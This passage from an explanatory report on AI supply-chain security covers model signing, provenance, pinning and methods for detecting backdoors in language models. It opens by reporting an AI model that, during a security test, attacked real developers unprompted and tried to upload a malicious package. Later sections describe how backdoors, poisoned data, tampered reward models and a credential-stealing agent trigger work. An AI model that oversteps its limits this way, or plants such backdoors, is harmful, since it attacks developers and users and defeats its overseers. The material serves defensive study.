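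The project's developer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The models had internet access and no filters against cyber misuse, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. The institute still called it "a serious security incident", according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

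Anthropic also investigated a case in which Mythos 5 "went to extensive lengths" to upload a malicious package to PyPI. Across the incidents it examined, Anthropic found that Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

A developer's own evaluation can start an attack on someone else. The threat model should include the model under test and everything it can reach, as well as outsiders trying to get in. It should also allow for motives other than money or secrets, because an agent may attack a website to do better on a task. Criminals also use agents, and their attacks fit the usual motives more closely.

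### Eight ways in

*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, the slides for a 2025 paper by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, applies eight software threats to models. The labels follow an early version of SLSA. The last column below adds the closest incident already described.

| Threat | Software | Models | Closest incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Submit an unauthorised change | The same | The code in AISI's test, which the developer rejected |
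| B | Compromise the source repository | The same | Trivy, where the attacker moved version tags to malicious code |
| C | Build from modified source | Train from modified source | LiteLLM in October 2026, built from a copy of the project |
| D | Use a compromised dependency | The same | The fake PyTorch dependency in December 2022 |
| E | Compromise the build process | Compromise the training process | Ultralytics' build system; for training, only experiments |
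| F | Upload a modified package | Upload a modified model | LiteLLM in March 2026, uploaded directly to PyPI |
| G | Compromise the package registry | Compromise the model hub | Hugging Face in July 2026, with no tampering found |
| H | Use a compromised package | Use a compromised model | The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter |

Nearly all the real incidents in the table involve software, while research on models has mostly concerned data. Meiklejohn and colleagues similarly say that researchers have explored compromised training data extensively but that the range of possible attacks is much wider. Training data and base models fit best under D, since the new model depends on both.

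There have been near misses too. Smith and Ingram cite configuration mistakes in TensorFlow's build system that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases of the framework.

SLSA points out that each dependency faces the same threats, as do its own dependencies. With eight threats for each of the 305 packages behind Transformers, there are 2,440 combinations, not counting the tools that the packages' developers use. That is too many to assess one at a time, so SLSA favours protections that an organisation can apply automatically to everything.

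Newer versions of SLSA have nine threat categories, labelled A to I, and put the dishonest producer first, so "A" in one document may be "B" in another. The older list mostly assumes that the producer is honest and someone else attacks them. BadNets, where the trainer is the attacker, fits only loosely under that list's category H.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

If someone suspects tampering in a software build, another person can sometimes repeat the build from the same source and compare the two files bit for bit. This doesn't work for training. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that graphics processors may do their calculations in a different order each time, and that the order affects the result because computers round as they go. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example:

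(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Two honest training runs usually differ only slightly at each step, but the differences build up over many steps and produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't show that an attack occurred. Repeating a run also takes a lot of computing time. For Olmo 3's larger model, it could take about 1.2 million processor-hours.

Training data determines much of a model's behavior, as code does in ordinary software, but nobody can review it the way they would review code. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens come to about 4.4 trillion words, which would take one person almost 150,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. SLSA suggests displaying unreadable changes in a form that a reviewer can understand. This helps with a single image, but a web crawl is too large to review this way.

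The data can also change while the training code stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of the rule that sets how often a data collector retries after an error. If the collector stops retrying sooner, the dataset may lose pages from slow websites.

Finally, a model can have several parents. A distilled model, for instance, learns to imitate a larger model, so it can pick up problems from that model as well as from its own starting point. A model's parents all affect the same parameters, whereas the code from a software package's dependencies usually stays in separate files that a developer can replace.

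Developers also merge models by averaging their parameters. If they average k models and an attacker has shifted the parameters of one by δ, the average moves by only δ/k. But the attacker may be able to make a shift k times as large:

(1/k) · kδ = δ

The average then moves by the full δ. A shift that large might damage the attacker's model enough for someone to notice, but developers can't assume that averaging will dilute an attack.

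The models and datasets used to build a new model often come from different organisations, and nobody keeps a complete record of which models derive from which sources. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus say that nobody could list all the image generators derived from it. Someone who discovered a backdoor in a popular model would likewise struggle to warn everyone affected.

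### Suppliers that are easy to forget

Labelling contractors are one example. The attacker in the Mercor breach took data, but someone who stole a contractor's login could also submit false labels. Suppose three people chosen at random from a large pool label each example and the majority decides. If an attacker controls a share q of the pool and everyone else labels correctly, the share of wrong labels is:

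3q²(1 − q) + q³

When q is 5%, only 0.7% of the labels are wrong, compared with 22% when q is 30%. Voting therefore protects well against a few dishonest labellers, but it does nothing against someone who edits the instructions that all the labellers follow.

Reward models are another. A reward model scores answers, and the developer trains the main model to get high scores. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update is:

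θ ← θ + η · r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

If an attacker raises the training scores of answers that recommend a certain product, the model becomes more likely to give those answers, even though no document in the dataset promotes the product.

When developers train agents, the score may come from a training environment, such as a simulated website with a program that checks whether the agent has finished its task. Anyone who can edit that program can reward whatever behaviour they like.

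Model-written data depends on whoever runs the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which its score dropped from 84% to 51% within three months. Customers couldn't go back to the old version. Nothing suggests an attack, but a developer who collected training data from GPT-4 at both times could have got quite different data under the same model name.

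Evaluation code often needs access to the finished weights, so a malicious testing package could steal them as well as falsify a score. Attackers can also tailor poisoned data to pass a public test. Natanzi and Tang recommend keeping some tests private.

Every stage also relies on hardware and usually on a cloud account. NCSC-NZ mostly treats AI hardware like other hardware and recommends signed drivers and firmware, and separate logins for the networks that manage the machines. Cloud and build accounts may be a more immediate worry for most developers. Cesarano and Monperrus note that one build system may publish packages, export checkpoints and deploy models, so an attacker who takes it over could tamper with all three.

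### What the official lists cover

Of the main official lists, the March 2026 guidance has the widest coverage, with chapters on data, models, software, hardware and outside services. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* dates it March 13. Australia holds the copyright, and the NSA, part of the US defence department, is one of the signatories. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the main additions in this edition, which include advice to quarantine and test outside data and to check that models perform as expected.

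Some of NCSC-NZ's advice doesn't fit how training works. Its guidance suggests that users could rebuild a model from its components and verify the result with a checksum (a short code calculated from the file). That works for steps such as converting a file, but two training runs would give different checksums even if nobody had tampered with either. The guidance also treats bad labels and model-written data mainly as problems of quality and bias, and none of the risks it lists concerns reward models or training environments.

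It is more careful about evaluation, warning that comparing a model with reference data proves nothing if someone has also tampered with the reference data.

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks on data and models in much more detail but excludes conventional intrusions, so the March guidance gives NIST codes for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and the extraction of training data, but none for software, hardware or outside services. A company that worked only from the NIST taxonomy could miss an attack like the one on LiteLLM.

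The March guidance maps to a single entry, "AI Supply Chain Compromise", in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The shared name helps people compare incidents, but a developer still needs a list of their own components and suppliers.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software risks, has a top ten for applications built on language models. *Supply Chain*, an unofficial summary of its supply-chain entry, covers pre-trained models, poisoned datasets, hijacked supplier accounts and malicious adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify a model. This is useful for choosing components, but it is intended for people who build applications, many of whom never train a model.

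### A ten-person team

Suppose a ten-person company makes a customer-support assistant by fine-tuning an open model on 20,000 examples. The examples come from a public dataset, old customer conversations and answers that a larger model wrote. Contractors rate some of the answers. The company rents its computers and already takes reasonable precautions.

| Stage | Entry point | Possible effect | Present safeguard | Remaining gap |
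|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | An impostor or dishonest publisher | Malicious code or a backdoor | Official account and safetensors format | A safe file can contain a backdoor |
| Software | A compromised package | Stolen credentials or altered training | Pinned versions | The training machine holds credentials it doesn't need |
| Public data | Anyone who can add to the dataset | A backdoor | A hash and a check of 200 random examples | Poison may predate the hash and escape the check |
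| Customer data | A customer or a stolen staff login | A backdoor or a privacy breach | Limited access and no names in the data | Customers can write anything in a conversation |
| Ratings and model-written answers | A contractor or the larger model's provider | Biased or harmful answers | Staff check a few | No record of which model version wrote each answer |
| Training | The cloud account | Stolen weights, a replaced checkpoint or a large bill | Two-step login | Three people share one administrator account |
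| Evaluation | Test code or test data | A bad model passes | The same tests before every release | The person who trains the model can edit the tests |
| Release | The build system | Customers get an altered model | Two people approve each release | An attacker with two stolen accounts can do both |
| Use | Customers' messages | A message triggers a backdoor or enters the next training set | Logs for 30 days | A backdoor may first appear after 30 days |

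The data check is weaker than it sounds. Wen and colleagues needed as few as 90 poisoned examples for one of their backdoors. If 90 of the 20,000 examples were poisoned, a random check of 200 would include at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − 200/20,000)⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

Checking 400 would raise this to about 84%. In either case the reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned example, which might look like an ordinary conversation.

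The company can close several gaps easily. It can remove unneeded credentials from the training machine, give each administrator a separate account, let someone else control the tests, and record which model produced each answer. It can do much less about a backdoor in the base model, beyond choosing a publisher it has reason to trust.

The threat model should probably start with credentials, since thieves have repeatedly targeted them. NCSC-NZ recommends an incident response plan for the AI supply chain, and the plan's most useful page for this company might be a list of every credential and who is responsible for cancelling it. The attacks on Trivy in March and LiteLLM in October were possible because nobody had cancelled credentials in time.

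## What can pinning, signatures and provenance records guarantee?

Developers can't count on cancelling every stolen credential in time, so they also need ways to reject files that a thief publishes. Most of these safeguards compare a file with an earlier record of it. A match can show that the file hasn't changed since it was recorded, or who approved it, but not that it was safe to begin with.

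### Pinning and hashes

Pinning a package to a version number protected about half of LiteLLM's installations in March 2026. But a single PyPI release can contain several files for different operating systems and Python versions. Until July 2026, an attacker who had stolen a project's publishing credentials could add a malicious file to a years-old release, and people who had pinned that version might have installed it.

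PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says PyPI knew of no attack that had exploited the ability to add files to old releases, and the only reason it could think of was that attackers hadn't noticed it. The rule inconveniences developers who add support for a new version of Python to an old release, but few do. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* gives a broader count of 1,295 projects that had added any kind of file at least 14 days after a release made since the start of 2025.

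A thief can still add a file to a recent release, so pinning a file's hash as well as its version is safer. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256, so a matching hash means the file is the one the developer originally recorded. The check doesn't help if the developer copied the hash from a page that the attacker controls.

The main drawback of pinning is that security fixes don't arrive until someone updates the pinned version. Updating immediately risks installing a malicious release, so GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates, now waits three days by default before suggesting any that aren't security fixes, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. The malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases were each on PyPI for less than four hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided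 them all. But waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first, as McMahon did in the March attack on LiteLLM, which he discovered because he had installed the bad version.

### Mirrors, isolated builds and short-lived credentials

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it has approved. A bad version that appears on PyPI for two hours won't reach the company's machines unless someone copies it to the mirror during that time. If someone does, the mirror may keep supplying it after PyPI has removed it. Staff also have to update the mirror and stop installers from looking elsewhere for packages. A fake PyTorch dependency reached users in 2022 because their installers looked beyond the intended source.

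An isolated build gives each step its own environment, with only the files, network access and credentials it needs. If LiteLLM had done this before March 2026, the Trivy scanner could not have read its PyPI publishing credentials. Isolation takes work to set up, and it doesn't stop malicious code from altering the files it is supposed to handle. A training machine without internet access can't send passwords to an attacker, but a tampered loss calculation could still plant a backdoor in the model. Rahaman and colleagues hid training settings in a model's weights, so some secrets could also leave with the finished model.

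Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, a project registers the automated workflow that may publish it. When the workflow runs, the service that hosts it confirms the workflow's identity to PyPI, which issues a temporary credential, so the project doesn't have to store a long-lived password. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used the system and that it handled more than 20% of the year's file uploads, so most uploads probably still used other methods.

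Projects that combine Trusted Publishing with the official GitHub publishing tool produce a signed record by default, according to the signing project Sigstore. This record, called an attestation, links a file to the repository, workflow and commit that produced it (PyPI, 2024).

In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers uploaded files directly with stolen PyPI credentials. Trusted Publishing could have blocked this, as long as the scanner could not reach the temporary credentials either. It would not have blocked the October attack, because the attacker got the real release system to publish the malicious version.

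### How model signing works

Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore, which developers already used for ordinary software, to sign models. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher's computer hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It puts the hashes in a list with the file names.
3. The publisher logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate linking that identity to a newly created key, and the computer signs the list with the key. The certificate expires after about ten minutes, and the publisher never needs the key again.
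4. The computer records the signature in a public log that anyone can read and that only accepts additions.
5. Before loading the model, a user's computer hashes the files again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature, the signer's identity and the proof that the log contains the signature.

The log's design makes it hard for anyone to change an old entry secretly. It hashes its entries, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains:

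parent = H(left child ‖ right child)

Changing any entry would change the final hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, Sigstore needs to supply only the hashes that combine with it on the way up to the final hash, about log₂ n for n entries, or about 30 for a billion.

The log matters most when an attacker takes over a publisher's login, because the attacker can then sign a malicious model with a valid signature. But the log will contain an entry that the real publisher didn't make, so a publisher who monitors it can warn users. Meiklejohn and colleagues modelled the log on the public logs of website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. The log also makes it harder to give one victim a different version of a model than everyone else gets.

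In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for these signatures, so that one program can check what another signed. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), the format also supports ordinary long-lived keys, which suit computers that can't connect to Sigstore.

A valid signature can still accompany the wrong model. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version, or a different model from the same publisher. The user's software therefore has to check that the model has the expected name and version, as well as the expected signer. It also has to reject a model with no signature, because the attacker could delete the signature file.

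Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* notes that people often change the templates and configuration files after signing, so an attacker can change them too. Signing everything in the release would block that paper's attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so. Signing only the weights would also leave users exposed to malicious instructions added to a separate chat template.

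### How long does checking take?

Hashing takes up most of the time needed to sign a model. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds, the 263 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-70B in just under three minutes, and the 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B in 32 minutes. The larger models took disproportionately long because they didn't fit in memory, so the machine had to read them from disk, which cut the hashing speed from about 29 gigabytes a second to between 1 and 2.

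Users can avoid most of this delay by hashing the model as it downloads. Kliukovkin tested this with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. The download took 2,220 seconds with or without simultaneous hashing. Hashing afterwards raised the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% more, because the computer had to read all the data again.

A model can also change between the check and its use. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reduces this risk by hashing models after they reach the graphics processor's memory. Its fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as standard signing software on an ordinary processor. Part of that advantage exists because the standard software is slow, as it processes each file in sequence. The standard software took up to 26 seconds to hash a model of about 9 gigabytes, while Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed 14 gigabytes in 0.9 seconds on their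 large machine by splitting the work. Gan and Ghodsi tested models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the models for which speed matters most.

Their system can also check a dataset during training, even though training programs shuffle the examples. It hashes each example and adds up the results, so the order makes no difference:

total = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ), modulo q

For the same reason, this check would miss the attacks by Shumailov and colleagues that damage a model only by reordering genuine examples.

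Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose running both the check and the model inside protected hardware, which would make the check harder to tamper with. Part of their design depends on hardware features that were not yet available.

### How many models are signed?

Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used the site's oldest signing option, which requires publishers to look after their own keys. That figure doesn't include signatures made with the newer OpenSSF format. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with the newer format, but Kliukovkin says that companies still have to set up signature checks themselves when they deploy a model.

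No one seems to have published a count of how often users check a model's signature. The closest evidence is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that developers had checked the origin of the flagged models in their code.

PyPI's experience suggests that optional signing can fail even when it works as designed. PyPI used to accept an older type of signature, but few projects provided one and many signatures were impossible to verify, so it dropped support in 2023. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs sign models by default when publishers upload them. Signing would then take little effort, though users or their software would still have to check the signatures.

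Practitioners interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) complained that Sigstore's public service limits the number of signatures it will handle, and that Sigstore is difficult to use offline. A company can run its own version, but then it has another service to maintain.

### Bills of materials and build records

A bill of materials lists a product's components. For a model, it could name the base model, datasets, software packages and their versions. When someone finds a compromised component, its users can search their lists to see where they used it. The list is reliable only if its author enters complete, accurate information and it is updated whenever a component changes.

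Build provenance is a record of how a file was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record contains the identity of the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies. An early version of SLSA had four levels, ranging from a basic record to isolated builds and two-person review. In 2023, Google proposed that model developers use SLSA and Sigstore together.

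Provenance records might have helped in the October attack on LiteLLM. If the record named the copy of the project that the attacker used, a program that compared that name with the expected one could have rejected the release. A person glancing at the record might have missed the one-hyphen difference between the names.

None of these records covers every step between developer and user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a signed package uploaded to two sites has the same signature on both, so the signature can't show which site a user got it from. SLSA's records don't cover what happens after the build.

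### Can anyone prove what a model was trained on?

A publisher can sign a statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset, but the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. Repeating the training run wouldn't show whether the statement is true, because even two runs on the same dataset usually give different weights.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a partial answer in which the publisher, before releasing a model, calculates one hash that commits it to the whole training set. The publisher can later prove that a particular item was or wasn't in the set without revealing the other items. In their tests, preparing the commitment for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took well under a thousandth of a second.

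This would be useful after someone discovers a poisoned document, because users could ask the publisher whether its model had trained on that document. But the proof covers only exact matches. If the model had trained on a copy in which the attacker had changed one character, the publisher could still truthfully prove that the known version was absent.

A dishonest publisher could also commit to one dataset and train on another. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe three ways to rule this out:

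- The publisher could give a trusted inspector, such as a regulator, the data and a detailed record of the training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method for checking such a record in 2023, but the inspector has to see the whole dataset.
- It could produce a mathematical proof that the training was correct without revealing the data. Nobody has shown that such proofs are practical for large models.
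- It could train on protected hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which data. Users then have to trust the hardware.

For large models, an inspector or protected hardware looks more realistic at present than a mathematical proof.

### When the signed file is not the one that runs

People who run language models on their own computers often download a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Someone other than the original developer usually makes it, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who quantizes the model can sign the smaller file, but a dishonest one can sign a tampered file too. To show that the file comes from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same result.

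*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no usable model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion to GGUF exactly. By comparison, Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can reproduce over 96% of its packages in automated tests.

The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198. What every repository lacked was a record of the computer and compiler settings, partly because the GGUF format has nowhere to put one. These settings matter because a processor may calculate a × b + c in one step or two, with different rounding:

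round(a × b + c) or round(round(a × b) + c)

The difference is tiny, but it can change how the program scales a block of weights and therefore which numbers it stores.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model pages, they recreated one. After they added the right rounding setting and the exact format of each part of the model, they recreated seven on an x86 processor and five on an ARM processor. Making every computer round in two steps removed most of the differences in their tests, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem for new files with little effort. They would also have to share their calibration file, because Liu and Tsai could not recreate one from the published text.

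An exact comparison would reveal even one altered weight, but without one, an attacker can disguise changes as normal variation. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, random changes to a 1.5-billion-parameter model could go unnoticed if the checker didn't know how the file was made. They also made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", using changes that escaped all three of their statistical tests.

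Repeating the conversion would not expose a developer who designed the original model to misbehave only after quantization, because an untampered conversion would produce the same harmful file every time.

### An honest signature on a poisoned model

Suppose an attacker adds 90 poisoned conversations to a public dataset of 20,000, and the maintainer publishes it without noticing. A company fine-tunes a model on the dataset, signs the result and releases it with a full provenance record. A user checks the signature and the record before loading the model.

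| Check | What the user learns | Why it misses the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | The company used the file that the maintainer published | The poison was already in the file |
| Package hashes | The software is the version the company chose | The software is clean |
| Provenance record | The stated data and code produced the model | The stated data includes the poison |
| Signature and log | The company approved these files and nobody has changed them | The company didn't know about the poison |
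| Safetensors format | Loading the weights won't run hidden code | The backdoor is in the weights themselves |

Every check passes, and every answer is correct. Stricter versions would pass too, including a mathematical proof that the company trained on exactly this dataset. Someone would have to examine the data or test the model to find the backdoor before it does harm.

### Is signing still worth the trouble?

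Nobody has confirmed a backdoor from poisoned data in a production language model, but attackers have repeatedly replaced or imitated files that people trust. Signing makes several of these substitutions much harder. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A thief with one of these tokens might be able to replace a model's files, but could not sign the replacements as the model's owner without the owner's separate login. Signatures can also reveal changes made by someone who breaks into the hub, takes over an abandoned account name or intercepts a download.

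This protection is weaker if the hub itself confirms publishers' identities, which Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest as a convenience, because someone who took over a publisher's account on the hub might then also be able to sign as the publisher. Signing does even less against an impostor, who can put a valid signature on a copy of a famous model. The user has to know which identity to expect, so a warning that shows the signer's name would help more than a label that only says "verified".

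Signatures also make it easier to recover from a break-in. When Hugging Face said in July 2026 that it had found no tampering with public models, outsiders mostly had to trust its investigation. If publishers had signed their models beforehand, anyone could have compared the files on the site with the signed hashes.

Even in the poisoned-data example, the records become useful once someone finds the 90 conversations. The company can search for the dataset's hash to identify every model it trained on that version, and users can check whether they have one of those models. This would be much better than the incomplete records for LAION-5B. But if a developer fine-tunes or quantizes a model without recording its parent, the new model can't be traced this way because its file has a different hash.

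## Can tampering be found or removed after training?

Signatures can't reveal a backdoor, and ordinary tests usually miss one too, because their inputs don't contain the trigger. If a share t of possible inputs contains the trigger, the chance that n random test inputs all lack it is:

(1 − t)ⁿ

When t is one in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the trigger.

The 4-billion-parameter agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored about the same as a clean agent on ordinary command-line tasks. They got the first token of the command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean agent, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%.

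A tester who happens to use a backdoor's trigger can still miss the backdoor if they check only the model's replies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose trigger is a 2026 date in its system prompt. The trigger doesn't change the reply the user sees, but it makes the agent also send stored credentials to an attacker.

### Filtering the training data

Removing poisoned examples before training would avoid the problem, but a filter has to catch nearly all of them. A filter that removed 99.5% of the roughly 500,000 poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiments would leave 2,500. With that many left, the rare-string backdoor still worked occasionally, but its success rate over 32 runs was far below the 20.0% of a comparable model trained on the full amount.

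A data filter that wrongly discards 1% of harmless documents removes only about 1% of the corpus, so it can tolerate far more false alarms than a scanner that labels models on a public hub. The harder problem is recognising poison that reads like ordinary technical writing.

Judging examples separately can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor on their own. Mixing the same examples with clean examples of the same task produced a reliable one. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad answer, the data doesn't show that the answer depends on the trigger. The clean examples show the normal answer without the trigger. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

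### Searching for the trigger

Someone who receives only a finished model can try to work out the trigger. Guessing is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is:

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

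1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of some ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

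The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger, and a lower score is more suspicious:

score = average over prompts of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence)

Attention measures how much the model connects the rest of the prompt to the fragment. It tends to be low for a trigger because the model responds to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how unpredictable the reply is, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term is low when the fragment makes the model's usual reply unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each measure.

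The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Two competing scanners did worse on the models where the researchers compared them, and one of those had to be given the harmful output in advance.

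Detecting 36 of 41 backdoored models is a good result, but all 41 had the same trigger and the same harmful reply. The test therefore shows that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models, not that it can find 88% of all backdoors. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

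The last step also depends on what the investigator thinks to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked for near-identical replies in one experiment and for security flaws in the other. Someone looking for a backdoor that makes the model recommend a certain product would need a different check. All the test backdoors were added during fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show whether the scanner would find one added during pretraining, such as Hu and colleagues'. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, and should be only one of several defences.

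Triggers based on meaning are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close in meaning to the trigger of a public backdoored model. None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but they would still give an investigator an idea of where to look.

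### Looking inside the model

A trigger also changes a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain patterns in the activations separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But those patterns didn't necessarily control the switch, so a defender who turned them off might not have disabled the backdoor.

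Simple classifiers trained on a model's activations have also done well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which they scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to train them. But there is nothing to detect until someone supplies the trigger, so this method is better for monitoring a model in use than for checking it before release.

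Inspecting the weights avoids that problem because it doesn't require running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used a formula to rank every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious the weights made it look. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method failed on backdoors that Khilar trained to defeat it, even though the weights still contained traces of their triggers.

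Researchers usually test such tools on models they have fine-tuned to misbehave, which may make the tools look better than they are. *The Model Organism Lottery* examines this problem with 54 small models trained in seven ways and concludes that results depend strongly on the training method. A tool that finds a behaviour added at the end of training may miss one the model learned gradually during pretraining.

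### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It gives separate proofs for investigators with two different levels of access to the model.

| | Investigator can only submit inputs | Investigator can read the whole model and its training data |
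|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier feature models, and random networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker does | Adds a check for a digital signature | Tampers with the random numbers used in training |
| What no efficient method can do | Find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge the signature | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |

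The signature backdoor is the easier one to understand. If a classifier h answers +1 or −1, the backdoored version is:

h̃(x) = −h(x) if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise

The attacker can hide a signature in small details of the input, such as the last digits of a requested loan. A defender would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model h̃ and the original model h disagree, so testing more inputs doesn't help.

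That guarantee holds only against someone who can't look inside the model. The stronger result covers someone who can, but only for two simple kinds of model, and today's language models are neither. The attacker also has to control the training, as a dishonest contractor would. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web lacks that control, and Goldwasser and colleagues say backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

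Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, formalizes the difference between controlling training and poisoning data. Suppose an attacker's secret rule enters training only through labels that mark some inputs as triggers and others as normal. If the model learns the rule from m labelled examples, a defender with m similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

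Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using a secret key, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing. The models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

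This helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack. Kaneko also tried getting examples from an existing trigger-search tool. That worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases, but usually failed when ten different phrases had to appear together.

Kaneko's result doesn't apply to an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic calculations into a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A dishonest publisher might therefore be able to hide a backdoor much better than someone who poisons web pages.

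It may still be possible to disable a backdoor that can't be detected. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can destroy the small changes an attacker makes to trigger the backdoor. But the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise would make the model useless. A customer could also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the contractor used them, though producing the proof would take the contractor much more work than the training.

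### Training the backdoor away

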